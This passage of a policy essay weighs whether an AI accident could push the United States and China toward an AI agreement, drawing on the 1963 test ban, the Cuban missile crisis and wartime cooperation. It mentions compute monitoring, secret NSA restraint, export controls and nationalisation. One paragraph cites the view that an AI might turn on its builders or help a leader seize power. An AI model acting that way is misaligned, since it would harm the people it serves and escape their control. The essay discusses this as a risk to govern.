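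The speed is encouraging, but the three countries had been discussing a test ban since 1958, while fallout from tests alarmed people around the world. Their main dispute was over underground tests, which could look like earthquakes on distant instruments. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept at most three. In July 1963 they left underground tests out of the treaty and agreed in under two weeks to ban the rest, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders.

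An AI agreement would be harder to negotiate than the 1963 nuclear test ban. The American and Chinese governments have not spent five years discussing the details of a limit on AI, and a secret training run leaves no fallout for a rival to collect. The two governments might still follow the approach of the 1963 treaty and agree first on whatever is easiest to check, for example by monitoring only the largest data centres and leaving smaller ones for later.

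The agreements of 1963 also did less than their reputation suggests. Neither removed any weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States when the crisis began, but it built enough afterwards to overtake the United States by the early 1970s. The two countries did not agree to cap them until 1972, nearly ten years after the crisis. If AI followed the same pattern, an accident might soon lead to better communication and a ban on one highly visible danger, while the race to build more capable AI continued for another decade.

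Not every frightening crisis brings rivals together. During the 1961 confrontation over Berlin, the Soviet Union ended an almost three-year pause in nuclear testing. The Cuban missile crisis may have helped the rivals reach an agreement because both leaders had seen how easily they could lose control of events, and because a modest treaty was almost ready to sign.

Kokotajlo points out that AI threatens its owner far more than nuclear weapons do. A country's missiles are very unlikely to explode by accident at home, but its AI might turn on the people who built it or help a leader become a dictator. Governments should therefore find restraint more attractive than earlier governments did with nuclear weapons. He prefers a comparison with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials constantly planned together even though Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project.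 He imagines hundreds of officials from each country managing Plan A similarly.

The wartime partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union shows that rivals can cooperate closely without trust. But it began only after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and Japan had attacked the United States, and it broke down soon after Germany and Japan were defeated. Both allies knew who the enemy was, whereas after an AI accident, many people in Washington and Beijing might still see the other country as the greater threat.

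### How an accident could make agreement harder

A government that discovers a dangerous ability in AI may try to hide it. In early December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported a hidden effort by the National Security Agency to slow AI work after a scare over encryption, and compared it to "a secret regulatory regime". Two days later, the agency disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause research into the encryption that protects online banking and private messages (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

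It is therefore unclear what the agency asked for, but it would have an understandable motive for secrecy, since a public warning that AI could break a widely used code would tell every rival where to look. Secret restraint might protect people for a while, but it could not start a bargain with China, which cannot match restraint it does not know about. If Chinese spies learned that American officials were keeping a code-breaking method to themselves, they would probably assume the Americans meant to use it.

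Governments may also respond by cutting off foreigners' access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, two days after the panel's survey closed, the US government used its export-control powers to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The panel had given an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order doesn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models. It shows that the US government can act quickly on its own, and a Chinese official might see such an order as another attempt to hold China back.

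An accident could also hurt cooperation if one country blames the other. If criminals used a freely available Chinese model to shut down American hospitals, many Americans would conclude that Chinese AI was dangerous, and Congress might demand tighter chip controls instead of talks. If the model were American, the public would be more likely to see a problem with AI in general. An accident is most likely to help cooperation if both countries suffer from it and neither can easily blame the other.

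Public anger might also affect the two governments unequally. American voters can punish a president who ignores them, while Chinese leaders have much more power to suppress protests. If only Washington felt pressure to slow down, its negotiators would have less leverage, since Beijing could expect American limits without offering anything in return. This may be one reason the council's respondents expected less from protests than from accidents.

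Finally, an accident can reveal how powerful AI has become. A general who learned that an AI had accidentally disabled an entire electricity network might want a similar system to use against an enemy. The government might take over the company that built the AI, both to make the system safer and to keep its abilities for the armed forces. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 23 per cent chance that the US government would control an American AI company or project before 2029. More than 60 per cent of the council's respondents thought such a takeover would leave fewer organisations able to build frontier AI. Having fewer organisations could make an agreement easier to check, but a takeover would also bring the work closer to the military, where governments are least willing to let inspectors in.

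Even an enormous disaster might not produce an adequate response. In October 2025, 34 forecasters on Metaculus estimated that if AI killed more than a million people before 2050, there would be a 78 per cent chance that governments would do too little in response. The group was small, and people disagree about what would be enough.
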